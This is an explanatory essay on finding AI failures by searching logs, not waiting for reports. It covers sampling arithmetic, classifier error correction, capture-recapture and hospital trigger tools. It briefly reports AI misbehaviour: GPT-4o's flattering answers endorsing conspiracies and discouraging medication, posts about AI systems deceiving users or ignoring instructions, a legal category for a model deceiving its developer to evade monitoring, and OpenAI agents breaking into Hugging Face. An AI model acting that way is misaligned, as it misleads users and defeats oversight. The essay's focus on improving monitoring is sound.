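# Finding AI Failures by Searching Records Instead of Waiting for Reports

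## Reports that arrive and failures that are looked for

Organisations that build or run AI systems learn of failures in two main ways. The first is passive reporting, which relies on a user, victim, worker or company to report a failure, either by choice or because they have a duty to. The second is active surveillance, in which people or programs regularly search records for failures, whether or not anyone has complained. These records are mostly logs, which store what a system received, produced and did. Aviation and medicine have run reporting systems for decades, while those for AI are young and still changing.

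In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter and agree with users to a harmful degree. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, people complained online that the chatbot had become annoying and unreliable, and that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Enough of them posted about the same fault that OpenAI noticed, and by 29 April, about a week after the release, it had withdrawn the update.

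Passive reporting worked fast here, but the conditions were favourable. As Dai and colleagues point out, the fault seemed to affect all kinds of users, and fawning answers make funny or alarming posts. A fault that affected only a small group of users, in answers nobody would think to share, could have lasted much longer. Some of the posted examples also came from people who were trying to provoke fawning answers, so the posts were a poor guide to how often the model misled people who asked ordinary questions.

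OpenAI could have found the same failure in its own logs. Suppose a reviewer had drawn 500 conversations at random from the week before the update and 500 from the days after it, and had marked every reply that endorsed a false or dangerous belief. This would be a sampled log review, which means reading a random sample of logs or decisions to estimate how often failures occur in the full set. If the share of marked replies had risen from 2 to 8 per cent, OpenAI would have had grounds to withdraw the update even if no one had complained. It would also have known roughly how common the problem was, which it could not learn from users' posts, however many there were.

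The imagined review could also miss failures. A reviewer has to know what to mark, and OpenAI had not recognised this fault before release. Dai and colleagues base much of their case for user reports on that difficulty, arguing that users have purposes and knowledge that a developer lacks and so run into kinds of failure that nobody has thought to check for. Advice to stop taking a medicine might also be too rare to appear among 500 conversations. Finally, the reviewer cannot find failures in conversations missing from the sampling frame, the list of records from which the sample is drawn. For instance, people can run openly released models on their own hardware, and Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, expect usage data from such small, scattered hosts to be difficult to collect at scale.

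### What a report needs

Before a failure is reported, someone has to notice it and attribute it to the AI system rather than to a clerk, a doctor or bad luck. That person also has to know where to report it and make the effort to do so.

A channel's capture rate is the share of actual failures it detects. Passive reporting captures a failure only if someone notices it, attributes it correctly, knows where to report it, and does so. Multiplying the shares of remaining failures that pass each step gives the capture rate. If, for illustration, half pass each step, the channel captures one failure in sixteen, about 6 per cent. A channel can therefore miss most failures even if no single step looks especially bad.

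It is hard to measure a channel's capture rate from that channel's records alone, because the failures it missed leave no trace there. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. This is good evidence against relying on automated detection alone, but it is not a capture rate, because the total excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors detected.

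### Where reports about AI go in 2026

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. By late September 2026 its numbering had reached 1697. That incident concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a system of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The headline doesn't suggest that the plate readers malfunctioned. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about an entry on police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. Entries like these are mostly news events in which AI played some part, so counting them gives the approximate frequency of such events but little information about how any one system behaves.

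The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that collects cases from news reports around the world. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public". The newer Loss of Control Observatory searches the social network X for posts in which users describe AI systems deceiving them or disregarding instructions. It belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and has funding from the UK's AI Security Institute.

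The OECD monitor and the Observatory search continually, but they search only reports, so they are not active surveillance. A failure that nobody noticed and described does not appear in the news or on X. Both systems therefore depend on the same four conditions as a complaint form.

Two laws also require companies to report incidents. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and credit scoring, to report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death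 and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Under the amendments of July 2026, some providers, chiefly those whose system runs on their own general-purpose model, report to the EU's AI Office instead (Osborne Clarke, 2026).

Article 73 probably requires few providers, if any, to file reports today. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists the reporting obligations as in force from 2 August 2026. But the article applies to high-risk systems, and the part of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk applies later. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

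California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is already in effect and covers developers of the most advanced models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of incident that qualify:

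- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

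California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A break-in that injures nobody will therefore often fall outside the law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and SB 53 did not cover the case, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

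Under both laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the company knows of the incident. A reporting duty gives a company a place to report and a reason to do so, but it does not ensure that anyone notices the failure or traces it to the AI system. Under Article 73, the report is due once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that reads none of its logs will have little to report and may break neither reporting rule, though the AI Act has a separate article on monitoring products after sale. The European Commission lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. That aim is hard to square with the definition of an incident, which, as Sidhu and colleagues note, depends on harm already done and leaves out near misses.

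Members of the public can report to the Californian office too. The section of the law that CounselStack reproduces requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not require information about how much people were using the model. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

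### The missing denominator

That omission is common to all these channels. A number of reports is only the top half of a rate. The bottom half, the denominator, would be the number of conversations, decisions or journeys in which the failure could have happened. Without it, a count mixes three quantities:

reports = amount of use × failures per use × capture rate

The Loss of Control Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, against 158 in June, and 1,664 in the year so far, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). July's count is 1.94 times June's. The systems may have become nearly twice as likely to misbehave, but the rise could also reflect more use and more reporting. If use had grown by 25 per cent and users had become 55 per cent more likely to post about failures, the count would have risen by the same factor (1.25 × 1.55) with no change in how often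 the systems failed. Those two percentages are made up, but the count alone gives no way to rule them out. July was also the month of the Hugging Face break-in, and people who have just read about one misbehaving agent may be more willing to post about their own. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* (2026) adds that most of the reports came from programmers who use AI in their daily work, and cautions that the tally relies heavily on what users decide to make public.

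Annual counts have the same defect. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. The article connects the rise with wider deployment, which is plausible, but greater press interest would produce the same increase. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gives 346 incidents for that database in 2025. Of those, 179 involved deepfake impersonation and 35 named ChatGPT, while the majority named no AI system. Even with OpenAI's usage figures, no one could turn the 35 into a failure rate for ChatGPT, because an unknown number of the cases that named no system may also involve it.

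The numerator, the count of incidents, is also uncertain. The OECD monitor reached 435 incidents in a month at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 a month over several months. At that average, it collects about as many incidents in five weeks as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both draw largely on news, and much of the gap presumably comes from their rules for collecting and grouping cases. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved questions whether a recurring failure is one incident or many and how to count harm that a single model spreads across many people. The GPT-4o update, for example, could reasonably count as one incident or as a very large number.

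Reports are more useful when they can be compared with a baseline. Administrators of VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system and one of the models for Dai and colleagues' proposal, look for adverse events that people report more often than the baseline frequency would predict, which then prompts further investigation. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments ask companies for the size of their user base and the total volume of model use, and that governments connect incident data with usage data. Companies have commercial reasons for keeping some of those numbers private, but outsiders can still learn something without them. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They add that estimating absolute prevalence, the share of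 all users or conversations concerned, from such posts would also require data on actual use.

### Three ways of searching

An active search starts with the records, so it can estimate how often failures occur, but whether it does depends on how the searcher chooses which records to read. Suppose an agency has a million automated decisions on file and 2,000 of them are wrong, though nobody there knows that number.

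The agency can read a random sample of the whole file to estimate, with a margin of uncertainty, how common errors are. Among 1,000 decisions, its staff should expect to find about two wrong ones, and might easily find none or five. With errors this rare, the estimate will be rough unless the sample is much larger. If staff repeat the exercise every month under the same rules, they can tell a real rise in errors from a rise in complaints. Sampling leaves nearly all of the 2,000 affected people unidentified, and staff will also miss any errors they don't recognise.

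The agency can instead use triggers to guide the search. A trigger is a sign in a record that makes a failure more likely and sends the record to closer review, such as an income figure that jumps tenfold from one month to the next. Say the trigger picks out 10,000 decisions and reviewers find 1,200 of them wrong. Each hour of reading now yields about 60 times as many errors as random reading would. The agency knows that at least 1,200 decisions were wrong, and that these make up 12 per cent of the flagged decisions. It does not know that there are 800 more errors among the 990,000 unflagged decisions, and it cannot give 1,200 in a million as the error rate. To find out what the trigger misses, staff would have to read a random sample of the unflagged decisions too. Comparisons over time also need care, because changing the trigger changes the count even if the decisions are no better or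 worse.

The third possibility is to re-examine every past decision. This removes sampling error and identifies the person affected by each error it finds, which an agency needs to know if it is going to pay people back. It is expensive, and at this scale it usually requires a rule for the correct outcome that staff or software can apply to every case. A mistake in that rule will recur throughout the review. The review also cannot detect an error if the file lacks the fact that would reveal it, and it misses people whom the system discouraged from applying, because they have no file. It counts errors only in past decisions, so if the agency has since changed its software, it still has to sample new decisions to learn how often the current version fails.

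## How many records must be read to find a rare failure

The agency in the last example had 2,000 wrong decisions in a million, or 1 in 500. Many AI failures are rarer than that. OpenAI has reported one sign of distress in 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1 in 1,400, and Anthropic has reported one kind of problem in about 1 in 6,000 Claude conversations. These figures are used here only as examples of rare events, and later sections explain how the companies got them.

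If a failure occurs in a share p of records, someone who reads n records at random has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding no example of it. That chance falls to 5 per cent when n is roughly 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the reader therefore needs about 4,300 records if the failure rate is 0.07 per cent and about 18,000 if it is 1 in 6,000. The size of the archive hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

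The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a search finds nothing. If n random records contain no failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A reviewer who read 500 random ChatGPT conversations and found no advice to stop taking a medicine could rule out rates above about 0.6 per cent. There could still be as many as 6,000 cases in every million conversations.

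The rule assumes that the reader chose the sample size and defined the failure beforehand, but developers often read until they feel safe and look for anything that might go wrong. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on 5,001 real sessions of coding agents, using a language model to identify the failures, which they sorted into 538 kinds. The bound fell below 10 per cent after an average of 3,045 labelled sessions. That is a lot of reading for a weak assurance, though coding agents can fail in an unusually large number of ways.

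Measuring a failure rate takes much more reading than finding one example. To estimate a rate p to within 20 per cent of its value, a reader needs about 96/p records, enough to find about 96 failures. The number found in a random sample typically varies by about its square root, here 9.8, and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side, or about a fifth of 96. The reader would need about 137,000 records if the rate is 0.07 per cent, and about 576,000 if it is 1 in 6,000. Halving the margin to 10 per cent quadruples both numbers.

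*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where measuring a model's failure rates before and after further training took a few hundred thousand runs. As a shortcut, it proposes making failures more frequent, measuring their rate under those conditions and extrapolating back to the ordinary rate. In one example, the estimate was within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, partly by luck. This may help testers who can rerun a model, but it can't be used on records of past conversations, because their failure rate can't be raised.

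One full-time reader would need about two and a half years to read 137,000 conversations at two minutes each. Software can do most of that work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, in which a language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 sampled items a day for each policy area. At that volume, Pinterest can typically detect weekly changes of 5 to 6.5 per cent in how often users see prohibited content. This measured rate correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is evidence against using reports to estimate it. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential.

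### When most flags are false

A classifier is a program, now often a language model, that labels each record as showing a given problem or not. Its recall is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean records that it flags by mistake. Take one million conversations with 100 real failures, and a classifier with 90 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent:

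| | Real failures | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 99.9 per cent of the conversations correctly, but only 90 of the 1,090 records it flags are real failures, a precision of 8 per cent. Reporting all 1,090 as failures would overstate the number of failures elevenfold.

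When failures are rare, false alarms distort the count far more than misses do. In this example, perfect recall would add 10 flags, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 500. In a milder case from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1 per cent of content breaks a rule and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1 per cent, so about half of the flags are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms, and does not trust a sudden rise in measured prevalence until staff have checked it.

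Raw counts from real classifiers can also be far too high. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8 per cent of 2,977 British police incident logs, and correcting for its errors lowered the figure to 5.0 per cent. For mental ill health, a more common problem, the correction was proportionally smaller, from 29.4 to 22.9 per cent. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines add-on "skills" for AI agents that may be risky in combination. An automated scan flagged 22.25 per cent of pairs, but after people checked 200 of the flagged cases, the estimate fell to at most 6.78 per cent.

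### Correcting the count

If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true prevalence. The flagged share consists of real failures and false alarms:

share flagged = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

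In the example, this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0001, which is the correct 100 failures per million.

The two numbers in the formula's numerator are nearly equal, so a small error in the false-alarm rate causes a large error in the answer. If the company believed the rate was 0.09 per cent instead of 0.1, the formula would give 211 failures, and at 0.11 per cent it would give minus 11. People would have to check about 384,000 clean conversations by hand to measure the false-alarm rate even to within a tenth of its value.

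The correction is much more reliable for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a scan that found security vulnerabilities in 26.1 per cent of agent skills. In a test set, the scanner had missed 17.5 per cent of the vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of the harmless ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the corrected figure was 26.5 per cent.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models that act as judges. It adds a confidence interval that allows for sampling error in both the judged records and the human-labelled set used to measure the judge's error rates. The formula implies that when failures are rare, nearly all the uncertainty from the human-labelled set comes from its clean records, so people should spend most of their labelling time on those.

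An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels. Suppose people find failures in 2 per cent of a random subset, while the classifier flags 5 per cent of that subset and 6 per cent of all records. In its simplest form, the method adds the one-point difference between the classifier's two rates to the human figure, giving 3 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this approach gives a tighter estimate than Rogan–Gladen from the same labels. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased if the human-labelled subset differs from the records of interest.

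Rogan–Gladen has a related weakness when someone measures a judge's error rates on one system and reuses them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions. One judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate, a measure of quality called Youden's J, was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. A company that compares logs from before and after an update runs the same risk, because its classifier may make different errors on the new version's replies. The company should have people label a fresh random sample from each version.

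Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a corrected figure. For rare failures, this check is necessary but not sufficient. The imagined classifier above has a very good J of 0.899, but its corrected count could still be 211 or minus 11.

If the classifier flags nothing, no correction can help, because the formula has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality check passed all of 100 test conversations in which a human analyst confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the language model behind the check had noted a suspected bug in 125 conversations. But its scoring sheet had no category for most of these bugs, and the final pass-or-fail verdict did not depend on the scores anyway. The study is a small company's preprint on computer-generated conversations, so the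 exact figures may not carry over to real customers.

### Reading what the classifier passed

A two-stage review avoids much of this trouble by covering every flagged record and a random sample of the rest. In the example, reviewers would read all 1,090 flagged conversations, discard the false alarms and confirm 90 failures.

Suppose the reviewers also read 5,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 0.06 per cent of the 998,910 unflagged conversations, or about 600, could still be failures. The classifier's recall could therefore be as low as 90 in 690, or 13 per cent. The classifier actually missed 10 failures and has 90 per cent recall, but the reviewers cannot know that from their sample. To show that recall was at least 50 per cent, they would need to read about 33,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures.

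*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) estimated how many road crashes in Texas involved a pregnant person. The state's crash forms have no field for pregnancy, but police officers sometimes mention it in their written accounts. A search for words such as "pregnan" and "trimester" flagged 6,840 of 5,018,079 accounts. A language model read all the flagged accounts and confirmed 5,333. It also read 499,306 randomly chosen unflagged accounts, and people checked its positive and borderline answers from that sample. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, with a 95 per cent interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

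Rafe and Das applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the flagged accounts. Most of these did mention a pregnancy, so the formula was stable. It would have been unstable across all five million accounts, because the share of positives was too close to zero.

The interval is narrow, but it covers only what officers wrote down. Rafe and Das used birth statistics to calculate how many pregnant drivers to expect in crashes, and officers mentioned at most 3.09 per cent of that number in any year. They were far more likely to mention a pregnancy if the driver was hurt. Log reviews also miss harm that leaves no trace in the log.

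Li and colleagues tested a similar division of labour, in which a language model labels every session and a random audit checks some of its labels. The reference labels needed fell from 3,045 to 896, but the sessions needed rose from 3,045 to 8,943 because the bound had to allow for the model's mistakes. The bound is valid only if the audit has some chance of picking each real failure, including those the model labelled clean.

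### Sampling more where the risk is higher

Reviewers can also divide the records by risk and read a larger share of the risky ones. Suppose a risk score puts 20,000 of the million conversations in a high-risk group that contains 95 of the 100 failures. If reviewers read 5,000 conversations from this group and 5,000 from the other 980,000, they would typically find about 24 failures in the high-risk sample and none in the other.

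Without weighting, 24 failures in 10,000 conversations would imply 2,400 per million, which is 24 times the true number. Weighting corrects for this: the reviewers read a quarter of the high-risk group, so each failure found there counts as 4, while a failure from the low-risk group would count as 196. All 24 came from the high-risk group, so the estimate is 24 × 4, or 96. A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain about one failure, and often none or two. Its typical error would be about 100 failures, compared with about 36 for the weighted sample.

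More than three quarters of the remaining variance (the square of that typical error) comes from the low-risk group, where one unexpected failure would triple the estimate. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports almost the same pattern in an audit of the reference answers for a test of AI systems that turn questions into database queries. Reviewers read all 73 flagged cases and samples of the rest, and estimated that between 12.2 and 22.8 per cent of the answers were defective. Three quarters of the variance came from a group of questions in which earlier automated checks had found nothing suspicious.

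Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection, based on how many people saw it and on a risk score, and weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance. Even items with low risk scores keep a small chance of selection. At the same labelling cost, this raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In simulations, a worse risk score widened the confidence interval but did not bias the estimate. Favouring risky items too strongly also widened the interval. At the most extreme setting Dobi and colleagues tried, a few heavily weighted items dominated the result, and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at the setting Pinterest uses.

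### Reviewers who disagree and users who recur

Reviewers make mistakes, which we have not accounted for so far. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations separately. They agreed on 72, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and only 8 conversations were on both lists. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

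The rule of three gives too low a limit when reviewers miss failures. If they recognise only 60 per cent of failures, 5,000 apparently clean conversations are consistent with up to about 1,000 missed failures, instead of 600. A reviewer who wrongly marked one clean conversation in 1,000 as a failure would report five failures among 5,000 clean conversations, which would scale up to about 1,000 false failures across all the unflagged conversations. A second person should therefore check every failure found in the unflagged sample. Clear questions also help. Two coders who looked for mentions of pregnancy in the Texas accounts reached a kappa of 0.944, excluding the few accounts that either coder was unsure about.

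The arithmetic is also valid only if the records are independent, which they are not when one person contributes many. If 5,000 clean conversations come from only 500 users, the upper limit on the share of affected users under the rule of three is 0.6 per cent, not 0.06. For a rate per conversation, the effective sample size depends on how alike each user's conversations are. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 5,000 give about as much information as 1,350 independent ones (5,000 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3).

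Reviewers can take one conversation per user, but heavy users then count for less than their share of the traffic. They can also keep all the conversations and widen the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the second approach to compare reviewers of the same 82 scientific papers. It drew whole papers at random, with repeats, 10,000 times, and redid the Rogan–Gladen correction each time with slightly different error rates. The spread of the results gave the interval. For chat logs, the analyst would draw users instead and include all of each user's conversations.

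### Comparing two lists

An organisation that has both complaints and a log review can use the overlap to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. Say users complained about 60 failures, a log review found 90, and 18 appear on both lists. The review found 18 of the 60 known from complaints, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all failures, the total is 90 / 0.3, or 300. In general:

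total = (first list × second list) / overlap

The overlap also gives an estimate of the share of failures that the complaint channel catches, which could not be estimated from complaint records alone. Users complained about 18 of the 90 failures the review found, or 20 per cent.

The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every failure is equally easy to catch, but Rafe and Das note that these assumptions often fail. With AI systems, a shocking reply is more likely both to provoke a complaint and to set off a classifier, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If the overlap in the example were 36 instead of 18, the estimate would fall from 300 to 150. If reviewers skip conversations that users have already complained about, the overlap is too small and the estimate too large.

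The same calculation works for two reviewers. For the pair in Zhang and colleagues' study, it gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 the two flagged between them. The true number is probably higher, because a second careful reader is likely to miss the same subtle defects as the first.

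## Trigger tools in hospital records

For years, hospitals have collected incident reports from staff and also searched patients' charts for harm that nobody reported. A widely used method for the search is the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit organisation, developed in 2003. Reviewers open charts drawn at random and use triggers to decide where in each chart to look. Because the triggers don't affect which charts are chosen, the hospital can calculate a rate of harm directly from the findings.

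### How a review works

Under the procedure in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009), a hospital draws ten charts at random every two weeks from adults who stayed at least 24 hours, excluding psychiatric and rehabilitation patients. Each chart must be closed, with the discharge summary and coding finished. The patient must also have left more than 30 days earlier, so that reviewers can see whether they had to return.

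Two reviewers, usually nurses, go through all ten charts separately and spend no more than 20 minutes on each. The limit applies to thick charts too, because reviewers in early tests tended to choose the short, easy ones, which would have biased the sample. They don't read a chart from front to back. They check the discharge codes, drug records, laboratory results and other likely places against a list of just over 50 triggers, such as these:

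- Naloxone reverses the effects of opioids, so a dose of it often means that staff gave a patient too much of a painkiller. If the patient had taken an overdose before arriving, it doesn't count.
- An INR above 6 means that the blood is clotting very slowly, often because of an anticoagulant such as warfarin. The reviewer then looks for bleeding, since the test result alone is not harm.
- A readmission within 30 days may be due to an infected wound or a blood clot after surgery.

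After finding a trigger, the reviewer reads the nearby notes to decide whether medical care caused or contributed to a physical injury. The injury must have required extra monitoring, treatment or hospital care, or led to death. Reviewers also count any harm they find without a trigger. They leave out psychological harm and, as far as possible, harm from care that staff failed to give. A stroke counts if an anticoagulant caused bleeding in the brain, but not if it happened because doctors failed to treat the patient's high blood pressure.

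The two reviewers then agree on one list. A physician, who normally sees only their summary, makes the final decision on each harm and its severity:

| Category | Harm |
|---|---|
| E | Temporary, and needed treatment or another intervention |
| F | Temporary, and led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent |
| H | Needed an intervention to keep the patient alive |
| I | Contributed to the patient's death |

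Categories A to D of the original scale cover errors that harmed nobody, and the tool does not count them. The hospital uses the final list to calculate harms per 1,000 patient days, harms per 100 admissions, and the percentage of admissions with at least one harm. Griffin and Resar recommend the first measure for tracking change. The percentage is easier to explain but less sensitive, because an admission with three harms counts only once.

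Reviewing twenty charts a month can be enough to estimate the rate of harm in hospitals because harm is common. If a third of patients suffer harm, a month's sample will usually include between 3 and 11 of them. Griffin and Resar advise hospitals to collect at least 12 two-week samples, or 120 charts, before drawing conclusions. That many charts would give the rate to within about 8 percentage points. The same schedule would be useless for a failure that occurs in only 0.07 per cent of charts, because reviewers would wait almost six years, on average, to see one case.

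### What reviewers found that reports had missed

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patients. The records were from October 2004 and came from three large American teaching hospitals with strong safety programmes. Reviewers using the trigger tool found 354 harms. An automated check of discharge codes, the Patient Safety Indicators, found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained 4.

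These add up to 393, which Classen and colleagues define as the number of harms that the three methods found between them. The tool's 90 per cent is therefore a share of the harms that at least one method detected, not a capture rate. *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy* (Sharek, 2012) instead describes the 393 as harms that experts had found by reading the charts, which would make the 90 per cent a capture rate.

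The three counts also add up exactly to the total at every level of severity, as if no harm had been found by more than one method. Classen and colleagues don't explain this, but they may have credited each harm to only one method. If they credited shared harms to the trigger tool, the codes caught more than 35 harms and the reports more than 4. Without knowing how many harms the methods shared, nobody can use these counts for a capture-recapture estimate.

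A separate test at one of the hospitals gives better evidence. A physician-led team read all the hospital's records on the sampled patients, including their longer medical histories. Of the patients this review found had been harmed, the trigger tool identified 94.9 per cent, the Patient Safety Indicators 5.8 per cent, a broader set of code checks 46.6 per cent, and voluntary reports none. The trigger tool flagged no patients whom the review found unharmed. However, the test covered only one hospital, IHI partly funded the study, and all its authors had ties to IHI.

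The trigger tool's advantage was smaller for the most serious harms. Of the eight that contributed to a death, Classen and colleagues report that the trigger tool found four and the code checks found four. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are a reason to keep a second method that takes little effort, even when the main search performs much better overall.

In *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (2014), Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues reviewed 20 charts a month at Linköping's university hospital in Sweden from 2009 to 2012, 960 in all, and found 271 harms. They searched the hospital's voluntary reporting system for each harm, using the date and the patient's birth data, and found 17 of them, or 6.3 per cent. With so few matches, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 10 per cent.

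Staff at the hospital reported readily, filing 24,834 reports over the four years, during which the hospital had 128,100 admissions of the kind sampled. Scaling up the 17 matches to all those admissions gives roughly 2,300 reported harms, or about a tenth of all the reports. Many of the rest presumably concerned near misses and risks, which the trigger tool excludes and which Rutberg and colleagues consider the strength of reporting systems. The hospital would have lost that information if it had replaced reporting with chart review.

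The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) made a similar comparison nationally. For its *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), nurses applied a modified trigger tool to the charts of 770 randomly chosen patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Physicians then read the flagged charts and found that a quarter of the 770 patients had been harmed during hospital stays in October 2018.

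HHS OIG then asked the hospitals what they had known, and concluded in its latest review, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), that half of the harms were missing from the hospitals' own systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals' answers covered 266 harms. Of these, 49 per cent were in no reporting or surveillance system, and the investigators could not tell for another 16 per cent. That leaves 94 captured harms, or 35 per cent.

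This is far above the Swedish 6.3 per cent, but the American figure covers both passive reporting and active surveillance. HHS OIG counted a harm as captured if it was in any of a hospital's systems. Medical record reviews had flagged 54 per cent of the 94 captured harms, and real-time patient monitoring had flagged 40 per cent.

### How far to trust the count

The rate of harm found by chart review depends on who reads the charts. Sharek, who had helped to develop similar tools for newborns and children, describes agreement between reviewers as excellent. Results still differ widely between places. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* describes the tool's use in Sicily, where 71 teams reviewed 14,706 charts from 44 public hospitals and found harm in 6.6 per cent, compared with 33.2 per cent in Classen and colleagues' study. Patients, care and record-keeping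 may all have differed, so the two figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the reviewers.

Some of the difference between hospitals' rates probably comes from their reviewers, because Griffin and Resar leave certain decisions to each team, such as how much vomiting counts as harm. They also recommend keeping the same team for as long as possible. A hospital can therefore compare its own rate from year to year with some confidence, but a ranking of hospitals would partly reflect how their reviewers made these decisions. Hospitals could also keep the two reviewers' separate lists and use the overlap to estimate how many harms both missed.

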